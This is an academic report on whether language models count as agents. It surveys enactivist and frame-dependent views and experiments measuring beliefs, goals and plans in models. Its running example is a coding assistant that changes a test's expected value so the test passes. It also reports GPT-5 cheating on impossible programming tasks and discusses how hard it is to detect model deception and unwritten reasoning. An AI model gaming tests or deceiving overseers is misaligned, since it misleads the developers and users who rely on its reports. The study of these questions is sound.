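The model partly fails the requirement that an agent be the source of its exchanges. A prompt starts the model, which keeps no internal state of its own between prompts. But the model also receives its own earlier output, and software that gives it memory, plans and tools increases its influence over what it receives next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to something that rolls downhill but can reshape part of the slope as it goes.

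Barandiaran and Almendros's remark about mistakes is the weakest part of their case. The coding assistant changed its approach after two failed tests without anyone pointing out the failures. They could answer that the assistant was only comparing a result with a target that somebody else had set, and had nothing to lose. That is a better argument, but it makes noticing errors irrelevant, because a system could catch all its errors and still have nothing at stake.

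Their use of habits also leaves open the possibility that a character in a language model's text could be an agent. The text often presents a character, such as a friendly assistant, and each reply in character makes the next one more likely to be in character too. The character might therefore be called a pattern that maintains itself, though so might a phrase that a model gets stuck repeating. To meet the definition, the character would have to change its exchange with the user in ways that protect it when something threatens to end it. It would not be enough for the character to persist, or to drift back as a system does to an attractor.

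Language models are awkward for enactivists because they use language fluently without having a body. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* points out that enactivists had long thought such competence impossible without "sense-making", the meaningful perspective that a living being has on its world. Either language models make sense of things without a living body, or this competence doesn't require sense-making. Barandiaran and Almendros in effect choose the second option. This lets them keep their definition of agency, but they can no longer infer an agent from good conversation, and they need a description of what produces the conversation.

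### A library that talks

For that description, they distinguish operations from actions. An operation is a series of events that somebody can interpret as leading to an end state, as when a calculator adds two numbers. An action has a purpose for whoever performs it. They use "task" for work that either an operation or an action can accomplish, so a person and a machine may complete the same task although only the person acts.

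They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that operates in conversation without supervision. They also compare it to a library that talks, because it lets people question a vast body of writing. The people who wrote that material had purposes, and the model's text retains the structure of purposeful writing. Further training keeps the output within limits people recognise as sensible. A plan from the coding assistant can therefore have steps in the right order, each serving the next, without any of them mattering to the assistant.

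Barandiaran and Almendros argue that such machines change human agency. A notebook extends a person's memory but stays passive while she thinks, whereas a model that completes her sentences as she types helps form what she means to say. They call the result "midtended" agency, with "mid-" marking its place between intentions formed wholly inside a person and thinking extended into passive tools such as the notebook.

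The fault in the online shop could have begun when a developer typed the name of a function for delivery charges and the model suggested a rule that orders of more than 50 euros ship free. She had not thought about whether an order of exactly 50 euros should qualify. The rule looked like what she was about to write, so she kept it and regarded it as her own.

The description "the model made a suggestion and she accepted it" needs no new word, and it fits when she stops to compare the suggestion with what she had in mind. It fits less well here because she had nothing definite in mind, and afterwards she may be unable to say which parts of the rule she decided on. This can happen even if the model isn't an agent, because the model only has to produce the next step before she has settled on one.

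### The argument from borrowed goals

An essay from 2026, which ACS, an Australian professional body for computing, republished from *The Conversation*, uses a similar idea to argue that AI agents have no mental states at all. It starts from consciousness. Theories of consciousness mostly explain the difference between conscious and unconscious mental states, so one should first ask whether a system has mental states of either kind. The argument then runs as follows:

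1. Every mental state is about something.
2. To think about or perceive something is to carry out a task, namely picking out some part of the world, and a task needs a goal.
3. A system therefore has mental states only if it has goals of its own.
4. People set the goals that ultimately drive an AI agent, and its sub-goals mean nothing apart from those.
5. An AI agent therefore has no mental states, and so no conscious ones.

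The essay supports the fourth step with an example from football. Running past a defender is pointless unless the player is trying to score, and moving a ball across a line counts as scoring only if people are playing football. Living things can supply the final goal themselves, because their thinking grew out of the processes that keep their bodies fed and warm. The essay allows that an artificial form of life might one day do the same.

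The second step is doubtful. A person hears a sudden bang without trying to, and a tune can run through someone's head when she would rather it stopped. The essay replies that even perception that seems passive becomes a task once we use it to find our way around. That may be true, but the person hears the bang before she uses it for that.

The football example shows that a sub-goal gets its point from a larger goal. It doesn't show that the larger goal must come from the player, who didn't invent football and may have taken it up because her parents made her. What seems to matter is that she now cares whether her team scores. The essay agrees, arguing that real agents have goals in order to promote things they care about. The argument then depends on whether AI systems care about anything, and the fact that people set the systems' goals can't settle that.

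### Orders, drives and trained aims

A soldier who digs a trench on an officer's orders digs it intentionally, even though the trench serves only the officer's plan, which the soldier may not know. An agent can therefore act on a goal that somebody else has set. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a social norm can likewise come from outside, as long as the individual makes it their own, acts on it, and is affected by success or failure. Barandiaran and Almendros add that someone who can make norms can also accept commands, but remains "open to revolt". The soldier, for example, obeys out of loyalty or fear, and might stop if the order became monstrous.

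Evolution gave animals their drives, so those may be borrowed too. An enactivist can answer that a norm depends on how an organism works now, not on where it came from. On this view, if lightning in a swamp assembled a perfect copy of a bacterium, sugar would be good for it immediately, although it had no ancestors. On Millikan's account, none of its parts would have a function yet, because they have no history of selection.

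Some drives, however, do not preserve the animal. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they leave the sea, swim upstream to spawn, and die soon afterwards, so the swim helps them reproduce but not survive. The definition requires only that behaviour help to maintain some of the animal's processes. The swim could meet this requirement by maintaining the salmon's own pattern of migrating, but then so could nearly any persistent behaviour, including a model's repetition of a phrase. It is more natural to conclude that an animal can have goals that don't come from its own survival, and the enactive account then needs another explanation of what makes those goals the animal's own.

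The third case is an agent system that keeps pursuing an aim from its training when its user instructs otherwise. GPT-5 did something like this when it cheated on impossible programming tasks against its instructions. The aim of passing the tests by any means did not come from the user. The people who trained the model presumably wanted programs that work, and used tests only to measure this. If they did not want the tests passed by any means either, the model had nobody to borrow that aim from, and the essay could not answer that it came from them.

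Barandiaran and colleagues give a better answer by excluding systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as one that optimises a fixed function. The exclusion applies even if nobody wants the function's maximum. The disobedient assistant also resembles the rebellious soldier only superficially, because the soldier risks punishment, while the assistant is in the same condition whether the test passes or fails.

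Two copies of the coding assistant could make identical edits but differ in how they keep running. A company pays for the first copy's server. The second sells its work, rents its own server with the earnings, looks for cheaper machines when money runs short, and permanently ceases to exist if it can't pay. Because the second copy must compute to earn money and earn money to keep computing, it comes much closer to meeting the enactive definition, although it isn't alive. An enactivist can accept this result, since only the second copy has a stake in what it does. But it seems odd that paying rent should decide whether the same edit to the same test was an action. The requirement seems more convincing as an account of when things matter to a system than of when a system acts.

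### Whether the conditions depend on the observer

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) rejects an assumption behind all these verdicts, that a system either meets a condition or does not. It splits normativity into two conditions, having a goal and adapting to pursue it, which brings the total to four. It argues that each condition holds only relative to a choice that somebody has to make first, and calls a set of such choices a reference frame.

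Their main illustration is a thermostat. The table works it through under two frames, for a thermostat set to 20 degrees.

| Condition | A frame in which it holds | A frame in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Draw the boundary around the sensor and switch | Draw it around the whole heated room, so that the switch is only a part |
| Source | Consider only the switch and the heater, so that the switch starts the heating | Add the person who set the dial, so that the switch passes on her choice |
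| Goal | Count any aim that fits the behaviour | Count an aim only if it predicts better than the rule "below 20, heat" |
| Adaptation | Count any change of output in response to input | Count only a change in the rule |

The last row shows the difference most clearly. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. In the first frame this is adaptation, because the output changes with the temperature. In the second frame it is not, because the same reading always produces the same response. To adapt in that sense, the thermostat would have to learn, say, that the room warms slowly and start heating at 20.5. The coding assistant also adapted only in the first frame. It changed its approach after each failed test, but its weights stayed fixed, so the same text would always have given it the same probabilities.

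A system's goals are hard to identify from its behaviour because some goals are consistent with any behaviour. A goal that assigns every outcome a value of zero, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Abel and colleagues jokingly suggest that a rock might have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. An observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals, to exclude such cases. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as part of the frame.

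Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reach a related view from anthropology and sociology. They treat agency as a status that arises from social interaction and can change with the observer or the legal setting. This is a plausible account of what gets called an agent, but people can apply the term by mistake.

Abel and colleagues show that different choices of frame can give different answers, but it doesn't follow that the choices are equally good. Two trains that collide do so in every frame of reference, even though their speeds vary from frame to frame. Some of the choices also look more like decisions about what a word means, just as changing the standard for "tall" doesn't change a man's height. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They mention predictive power as one possible guide, and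 if it worked, the choice would no longer be arbitrary.

Enactivists have two answers of their own. The first is that if every agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, that observer needs another observer, and so on without end. This is not decisive, because Abel and colleagues could reply that the observer's boundary is also relative to a frame, and that nobody has to draw it before the observer can look at a thermostat. The second answer is that dependence between processes can be tested. If a bacterium's metabolism stops, its membrane decays wherever a biologist draws its boundary, whereas a thermostat's sensor is unaffected if the heater breaks.

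The test gives a clear result for the bacterium and the thermostat, but it leaves some choices open. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition that the system changes or as one more variable in the exchange, and that this choice affects what counts as the source. They also ask whether features of the environment that depend on an agent should count as part of it. A beaver's dam decays without the beaver, and the beaver depends on the pond behind the dam, so by the test the dam seems to be part of the beaver.

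A language model raises the same problem on a larger scale. Its weights would survive if it never produced another word, so on its own it fails the test. But customers pay for its answers, and their payments keep the servers running to produce more. The model, the company and its staff therefore form a network whose parts maintain one another. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for non-biological self-maintaining networks, so an enactivist could accept the company as an agent and treat the model as one of its organs.

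## Do tests find beliefs, goals and plans in current models?

Even if a language model is only an organ of the company that runs it, it might still have beliefs, goals and plans, since Davidson and Dennett don't require a system to keep itself in existence. Researchers have begun to test for all three. This is difficult partly because a belief leads to an action only in combination with a goal. If the coding assistant changes the 0 to a 5, it may believe that 5 is the right charge and want the test to be correct, or it may believe that 0 is right and only want the test to pass. Experimenters therefore usually fix either the goal or the belief and test for the other.

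### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for beliefs by telling models what to aim for. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about something, that single number should predict its answers to many differently worded questions. They used 500 cases from each of three subjects.

| Subject | What the model doesn't know | A decision that depends on it |
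|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether a patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | Whether a certain player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | Whether a survey experiment gave a higher average result in condition A than in condition B | Which condition to study further |

Each model answered 16 prompts about each case, three about how likely the unknown fact was and 13 about which decision to make. One of the decision prompts gave no further guidance, and the other twelve expressed four probability thresholds in three ways each. For a threshold of 20%, one prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another described missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient was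 ill and lost 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is q, the bet is worth 4q − (1 − q) points on average, which is positive when q is above 20%, so all three prompts call for the same decision.

Smolin and Wilder gave each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Their formula for a yes-or-no decision can be written as

p/(1 − p) = [ z/(1 − z) ÷ t/(1 − t) ]ᵇ

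where p is the probability that the model answers yes, t is the value of z at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no, and b is how sharply its answers change around t. If t is 0.2 and b is 3, the model recommends screening about 95% of the time when z is 0.4 and about 8% of the time when z is 0.1. When a prompt asks for the probability as a number, the formula assumes that the model's answers average z.

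They estimated t and b for each prompt from some of the cases and tested those estimates on others. In the test cases, they calculated z from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then calculated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

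For the strongest of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not detectably improve the results.

A formula fitted separately to every prompt might succeed only because it has many adjustable parts. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted a shared formula to two of the subjects and predicted decisions in the third, or fitted it to two ways of expressing a threshold and predicted decisions for the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became much less accurate for the weaker ones. Accurate predictions in this test are better evidence of a general pattern, because the formula used to predict votes in Werewolf, for example, was fitted only to decisions in other subjects, such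 as those about kidney patients.

Weaker models also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other words. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief but don't convert them consistently into probabilities and decisions, since their answers tended to rise with z under each wording. People are inconsistent in similar ways. In the strongest models, the differences between wordings had largely disappeared. Their answers to one direct question about the probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers together.

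The shop's developer could use this method to find out whether the assistant's edit was an honest mistake. Suppose the assistant's answers to a range of questions, asked just before the edit, consistently imply that it is 95% sure orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free. If it then changes the expected charge to 5, it probably isn't trying to correct the test. But Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions, so we don't yet know how well a belief measured this way predicts behaviour over a long session.

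The results show that attributing beliefs to strong models helps predict what they do. They give less support to the claim that the models believe things as people do. A medical calculator could turn a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk score, compare it with any threshold and pass the kidney test perfectly, though few people would say it believed the patient was ill. An interpretationist could reply that the calculator can't play Werewolf, and that beliefs are worth attributing to a system only if they explain a wide range of behaviour. Someone who shares Fodor's view would still ask whether anything inside the model corresponds to z. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, so it may have made a new estimate from the same facts every time. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

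### Scoring behaviour against a goal

An experimenter can test for a goal by fixing what the system knows and seeing how well the goal predicts what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a score. It defines goal-directedness as how far behaviour is explained by its tendency to bring about a particular outcome.

In their example, a mouse sees some cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U(d) be the value of the outcome of option d, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. An observer who thinks the mouse wants the cheese predicts option d with probability

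π(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′))

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the temperature formula again, with β in place of 1/T. A mouse with β = 0 chooses at random, and a higher β means that it chooses the better option more reliably. The score is

G = highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln π(d) − ln(1/N)]

where N is the number of options. It measures how much better the goal predicts the mouse's choices than guessing does. The best β here is ln 2, which gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average of ln π(d) is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well.

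Success is weaker evidence of a goal when the goal is easy. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents crossing a small windy grid beside a cliff, and enlarged the target area in some versions. As the target area grew, even the best possible behaviour scored lower for that goal, because more of the other possible behaviours also did well.

The score compares a goal's predictions with guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared them with simple rules. A thermostat could therefore get the highest possible score for the goal of keeping a room warm, even though a simple rule predicts its behaviour just as well. A goal with a high score predicts behaviour but may not be the best explanation of it.

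The observer also has to choose suitable outcomes. A system that always produces the same output would get the highest score for the "goal" of producing that output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on its own text would tell us little. It would make more sense to score the coding assistant on something its text affects, such as whether the test passes or whether the shop charges the right amount.

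In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so nothing distinguishes a mouse that seeks black holes from one that wanders at random. This is a weak objection to MacDermott and colleagues' score, because they present the score as a measure of evidence, and the mouse's movements give no evidence either way.

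Their point about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Similarly, the coding assistant may be trying to pass this test, pass all the tests, or please the developer, and each goal predicts the edit. Experiments can rule some of them out. For example, the developer could say that she will be pleased only if nobody touches the tests. Other possibilities will always remain, but this is also true of people's goals, and we don't usually conclude that people have none.

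In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness inside models. They started from the idea that a system rewarded in only a few situations has to look further ahead. As a rough equivalent, they trained versions of Llama 2 7B on mathematical text, counting either every token towards the loss or only one random token in each text. A classifier could tell from the activations which kind of training a version had received, even for versions trained on a different dataset. But counting fewer of a model's predictions doesn't require it to look further ahead, so the classifier may have detected a trace of the training method that has nothing to do with goals.

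### Whether a model does its best

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may be unable to find it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing each model's result on a task with the best result its own abilities would allow. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A weak model can therefore get the full score of 1 on a task that it does badly.

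In one task, a model was given up to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block was typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.2. To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues gave the model a separate task in which it only had to find a block's height. They then simulated towers built by someone who made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

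Two blocks chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average. If the simulation gives 17.4 centimetres and the model's own towers average 16.8, the score is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four main tasks and in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score measures something more general than skill at one task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

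Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The figures are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the comparison between what a model does and what it can do is still useful.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because it may have another goal that competes with the one in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues mention that training may also have rewarded short answers or quick results. In the same session, the coding assistant could score low on getting the delivery charges right and high on passing the test.

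Later studies look at which goals models choose and whether their preferences affect their behaviour. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models kept using the first solution they found or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were very similar. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a consistent gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, but didn't test the latest frontier ones. If a system prefers one outcome but doesn't act to get it, Davidson's account gives us little reason to call the preference a desire.

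### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with a search for maps and plans inside the model. GPT-OSS-20B received the whole of a grid with walls as text and moved through it one square at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. A model that had memorised particular layouts would probably have done worse on the altered grids.

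They then blocked the route with a locked door and put a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without a key.

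The goal of reaching the square predicts most of these moves, but not the detours for a useless key. One could add a second goal, collecting keys, or suppose that the model believed the key might be needed. A statistical explanation is at least as plausible, because people in text about games usually pick up the keys they find. The model's behaviour was therefore partly goal-directed and partly a response to a familiar cue.

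Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. So some moves that are mistakes on the real grid may be sensible on the model's map, just as a person may take a wrong turn because of a false belief about the route.

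To show that a model uses such a plan, an experimenter has to change the plan, as Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's record of the board.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in poetry in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas) for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that produces one token at a time could instead have started the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

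When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added the feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the early activity affected both the last word and the words that prepared for it. Arghal and colleagues cite this work alongside several other studies in which models selected later output before generating the tokens in between.

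This mechanism is compatible with the intentional description, just as a poet can have a plan even if we find the brain activity that keeps the rhyme in mind. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model chose the word before reaching it and that the early activity affected the line. If either had been false, the mechanism would have counted against a plan.

The mechanism also helps with the problem of Davidson's climber, whose desire and belief caused him to let go unintentionally. In the couplet, the representation of "rabbit" affected the final word partly by shaping a line in which that word made sense, which looks much more like carrying out a plan than like a slip.

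The experiment therefore supports calling the state a plan in the limited sense that it represents a later output and organises the steps towards it. This is part of what Bratman means by an intention. He also expects an intention to resist reconsideration and rule out conflicting plans, and a single line of verse gives little opportunity to test either. The experiment also doesn't show that the model wanted the lines to rhyme. Similarly, if researchers found that the coding assistant represented the edited test before it opened the file, they would have evidence of a plan to edit the test but would still have to find out what the plan was for.

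### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

Smolin and Wilder could infer beliefs because their prompts told the models what to aim for. Outside an experiment, an observer may know neither a model's beliefs nor its aims. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this makes it hard to test programs meant to detect whether a model is deceiving someone. Researchers can test such a program only on examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief for some purpose, so to label an example, researchers must decide what the model believed and wanted.

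With animals, we can usually guess the goal. If a dog wants food and goes to a cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. But a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may just have learned that whining gets the door opened, and may not be trying to mislead its owner. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably has a habit rather than a plan that depends on what the owner believes.

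Language models are harder to interpret because we know less about their goals, and because a prompt may change their beliefs or start a role-play. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents, and the President has just asked whether there was a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but wrote its answer like a scene in a novel, describing its own posture and expression. It may have been lying, or it may have been writing fiction on request. When Smith and colleagues asked models about prompts from the same collection, the larger and newer ones mostly answered that such prompts were unlikely to come up in real use.

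In another test, Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. It kept calling itself Qwen under questioning and was hard to convince otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues therefore think the original prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its answers were false but not deceptive.

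The edit in the shop example is open to at least three interpretations.

| What the assistant believes | What it wants | What it should do if the developer confirms that the charge should be 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 is the right charge | A correct test | Restore the test |
| 0 is the right charge | A pass by any means | Keep the edit, unless this stops it getting a pass |
| The session is only an exercise | To play along with the exercise | Depends on what it thinks the exercise is |

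The session log doesn't distinguish these interpretations, but the developer's message might. Smith and colleagues also recommend comparing closely related situations, and suggest that systems that act may be easier to interpret than systems that only talk, because their actions can contradict their words. Some uncertainty would remain, as it does with people. If a man says he left his keycard at home, we may never know whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but this rarely matters. It does matter whether the coding assistant made an honest mistake or wanted to pass by any means, because in the second case it may cheat again on the next task.

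### Written reasoning as evidence

We can't rely on the assistant's written reasoning to tell these interpretations apart, because a model can write down a reason and then ignore it. This also makes written reasoning weaker evidence than it seems of deliberate agency, which requires an agent to weigh reasons before it acts. In one of the tower tasks that Everitt and colleagues set, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then took no more.

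Smith and colleagues accept that if a model writes that it intends to deceive somebody, this is usually clear evidence that it does. But a model may intend to deceive without writing so, because its written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. They thought that models in late 2025 generally couldn't carry out complicated deception without writing out their reasoning. Later models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or may write it in a form that people can't read.

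The work with grids suggests a model may have a plan before it writes any reasoning. Probes could recover several future moves from GPT-OSS-20B's activations before the model had written anything about its next move. After it had written its reasoning, its activations carried more information about the immediate move and less about the longer plan, and it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1. The reasoning may have helped the model choose its move, or it may partly have reported a choice the model had already begun to make.

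Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers were more alike when they followed the same piece of reasoning, so the text does affect the answers, though perhaps not because of the reasons it gives. Suppose the coding assistant writes "The expected value is out of date" before editing the test. The developer could change that sentence to "The expected value is correct" and rerun the session from that point. If the assistant still edits the test, the original sentence probably wasn't its reason. If it repairs the program instead, the sentence made a difference, which is some evidence that the assistant was weighing what it wrote.

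## Is there a weaker sense in which a generative model is an agent?

The experiments on current models support some talk of beliefs, goals and plans, but none of them shows that a model acts for reasons in Davidson's sense. Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed weaker senses of "agent" that leave out part of what he requires. If the coding assistant is an agent in one of these senses, the word could apply to the weights, the session, the character that the session presents, or the whole system with its tools.

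### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi's proposal requires the least of an agent. According to the Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the abstract of one of his lectures, AI systems solve problems and achieve important results without understanding or intending anything. Floridi regards them as a new kind of agency rather than a new kind of intelligence.

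Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined "agent" in 2004. They start with any system that affects its environment, which includes earthquakes, and then add three criteria. The system and its environment must be able to affect each other, the system must be able to change its state without an outside trigger, and it must be able to change the rules by which its state changes.

Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that if people and earthquakes are both agents, "agent" is no more informative than "cause". The extra criteria exclude the earthquake because it doesn't revise its own rules, but they are harder to apply to a language model. The coding assistant's weights are fixed, so it changes its rules only if we count the text of the session as part of them.

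Van Lier also argues that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text alone. A user has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections, which takes understanding. In her view the agent is the user and the model together, with the user in charge, so the agent doesn't lack intelligence. Her view fits the chatbots of 2023, when she was writing, better than it fits the coding assistant, which may take several hundred steps after one instruction. The shop's developer supplies the aim but may not understand any of the steps, so their success can't depend on her understanding them.

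In *Social Agency for Artifacts* (2024), John Symons and Syed Abumusab argue that chatbots and similar artefacts can have a social agency unlike that of human adults, for instance as companions or carers. This leaves open whether the machine has beliefs or intentions. One objection is that a teddy bear also has a role in a child's life, though it does nothing. A defender can reply that a chatbot contributes sentences that nobody else in the exchange supplied. That makes it a participant, but it doesn't show that the chatbot means anything by those sentences. Timaite and Castelle add a reason for suspicion, since companies may benefit if the public sees a model as an agent and blames it instead of them.

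### Profiles instead of a verdict

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the usual definitions of agency don't distinguish between AI systems. He thinks that no AI system is an agent on Davidson's account, while all of them meet the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, because any AI system is distinguishable from its surroundings, uses computing resources and has a programmed goal. Enactivists would reject the last point, since a programmed goal isn't the system's own. But their account then excludes every current system, so a program that reads X-rays is still classified the same way as a humanoid robot. Longin recommends a scale with intermediate kinds of agency.

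Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the single scale with five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** The system seeks certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. It scores higher if it works out which action would lead to the most valuable outcome, instead of relying on habit.
- **Autonomy.** It can start acting by itself, and it relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
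- **Efficacy.** It affects the world without somebody else carrying out its suggestions.
- **Planning.** It has learned to do things that are useful only because of what they make possible later.
- **Intentionality.** It acts for reasons. In Dung's account, having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them is enough for this.

Intentional agency is therefore only one of the five dimensions, and a system can score well on the others without it. Dung also argues that we cannot always say which of two systems has more agency, since each may score higher on a different dimension.

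Efficacy is the most questionable dimension. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have diminished agency. Many readers would say that the condition blocks their agency rather than reducing it. He can answer that their profile shows this, because they still score high on the other dimensions. Keeping the dimension is also useful in practice, because it distinguishes a chatbot that suggests changing a test from an agent system that changes it.

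### Seven capacities and three systems

*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), lists seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. A motion-sensitive light has almost none of them, since it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has more. It has no nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent, as long as we remember how limited its capacities are.

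The table shows how three systems built on language models score on Chai and Railton's capacities. The scores are this report's, not theirs, and a reader could reasonably move several of them up or down a step.

| Capacity | Pretrained model completing a text | Chat assistant without tools | Agent system on a long coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing its surroundings, its own state and its options | Medium: can keep a record of what the text describes | Medium: also receives the user's answers | High: also reads files, test results and a list of tools |
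| Having goals and using resources to reach them | Low: its text follows whatever aim the supposed writer has | Medium: keeps to the user's request over many turns | Medium: tries several routes, but familiar cues can distract it |
| Giving its options an expected value | None: gives them only probabilities | Low: training favoured well-rated answers, perhaps only as habits | Low: may compare repairs in writing, perhaps without effect |
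| Selecting and starting an action | None: separate software draws the next token | Low: can answer, ask a question or refuse | Medium: picks the next file, tool or repair |
| Planning and checking its own progress | Low: may prepare for some later tokens | Low: can prepare a rhyme before writing the line | High: writes a plan, runs tests and changes course |
| Learning from unexpected results | None: receives only its own text | Low: the user can correct it until the conversation ends | Medium: test results can correct it until the session ends |
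| Doing all this without outside control | None: continues a text that somebody supplies | Low: gives one reply to each message | Medium: takes hundreds of steps, but towards a goal that somebody set |

The chat assistant and the agent system could have the same weights. The agent system scores higher mainly because of the software around the model, which gives it files to read, tests that can show its mistakes and a loop that keeps calling it. The pretrained model and the chat assistant run on similar software, but reinforcement learning has changed the chat assistant's weights.

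All three systems score lowest on assigning expected values to their options. This capacity is closest to Davidson's account, so the agent system's high scores on other capacities don't show that it acts for reasons. Its low score on this one partly reflects a lack of evidence, and would rise if experiments showed that models compare outcomes before they act.

A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of the room and start itself when dust builds up. It is more independent than a chat assistant but can represent far less, so it isn't clear which is more of an agent.

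Critics may say that a profile avoids the question because it doesn't specify how much of each capacity a system needs. Chai and Railton's best answer is that the capacities work together. A system that represents its surroundings, has a goal and learns from its errors can pursue that goal through changing circumstances, which it couldn't do with only one of these capacities. There may be no sharp line between agents and other things, but the distinction can still be useful, like the one between hills and mountains.

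Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of the goals of such systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go. The system forms only the sub-goals. Chai and Railton don't think an agent's goals have to come from outside, since people and animals revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans.

### The model as a player of roles

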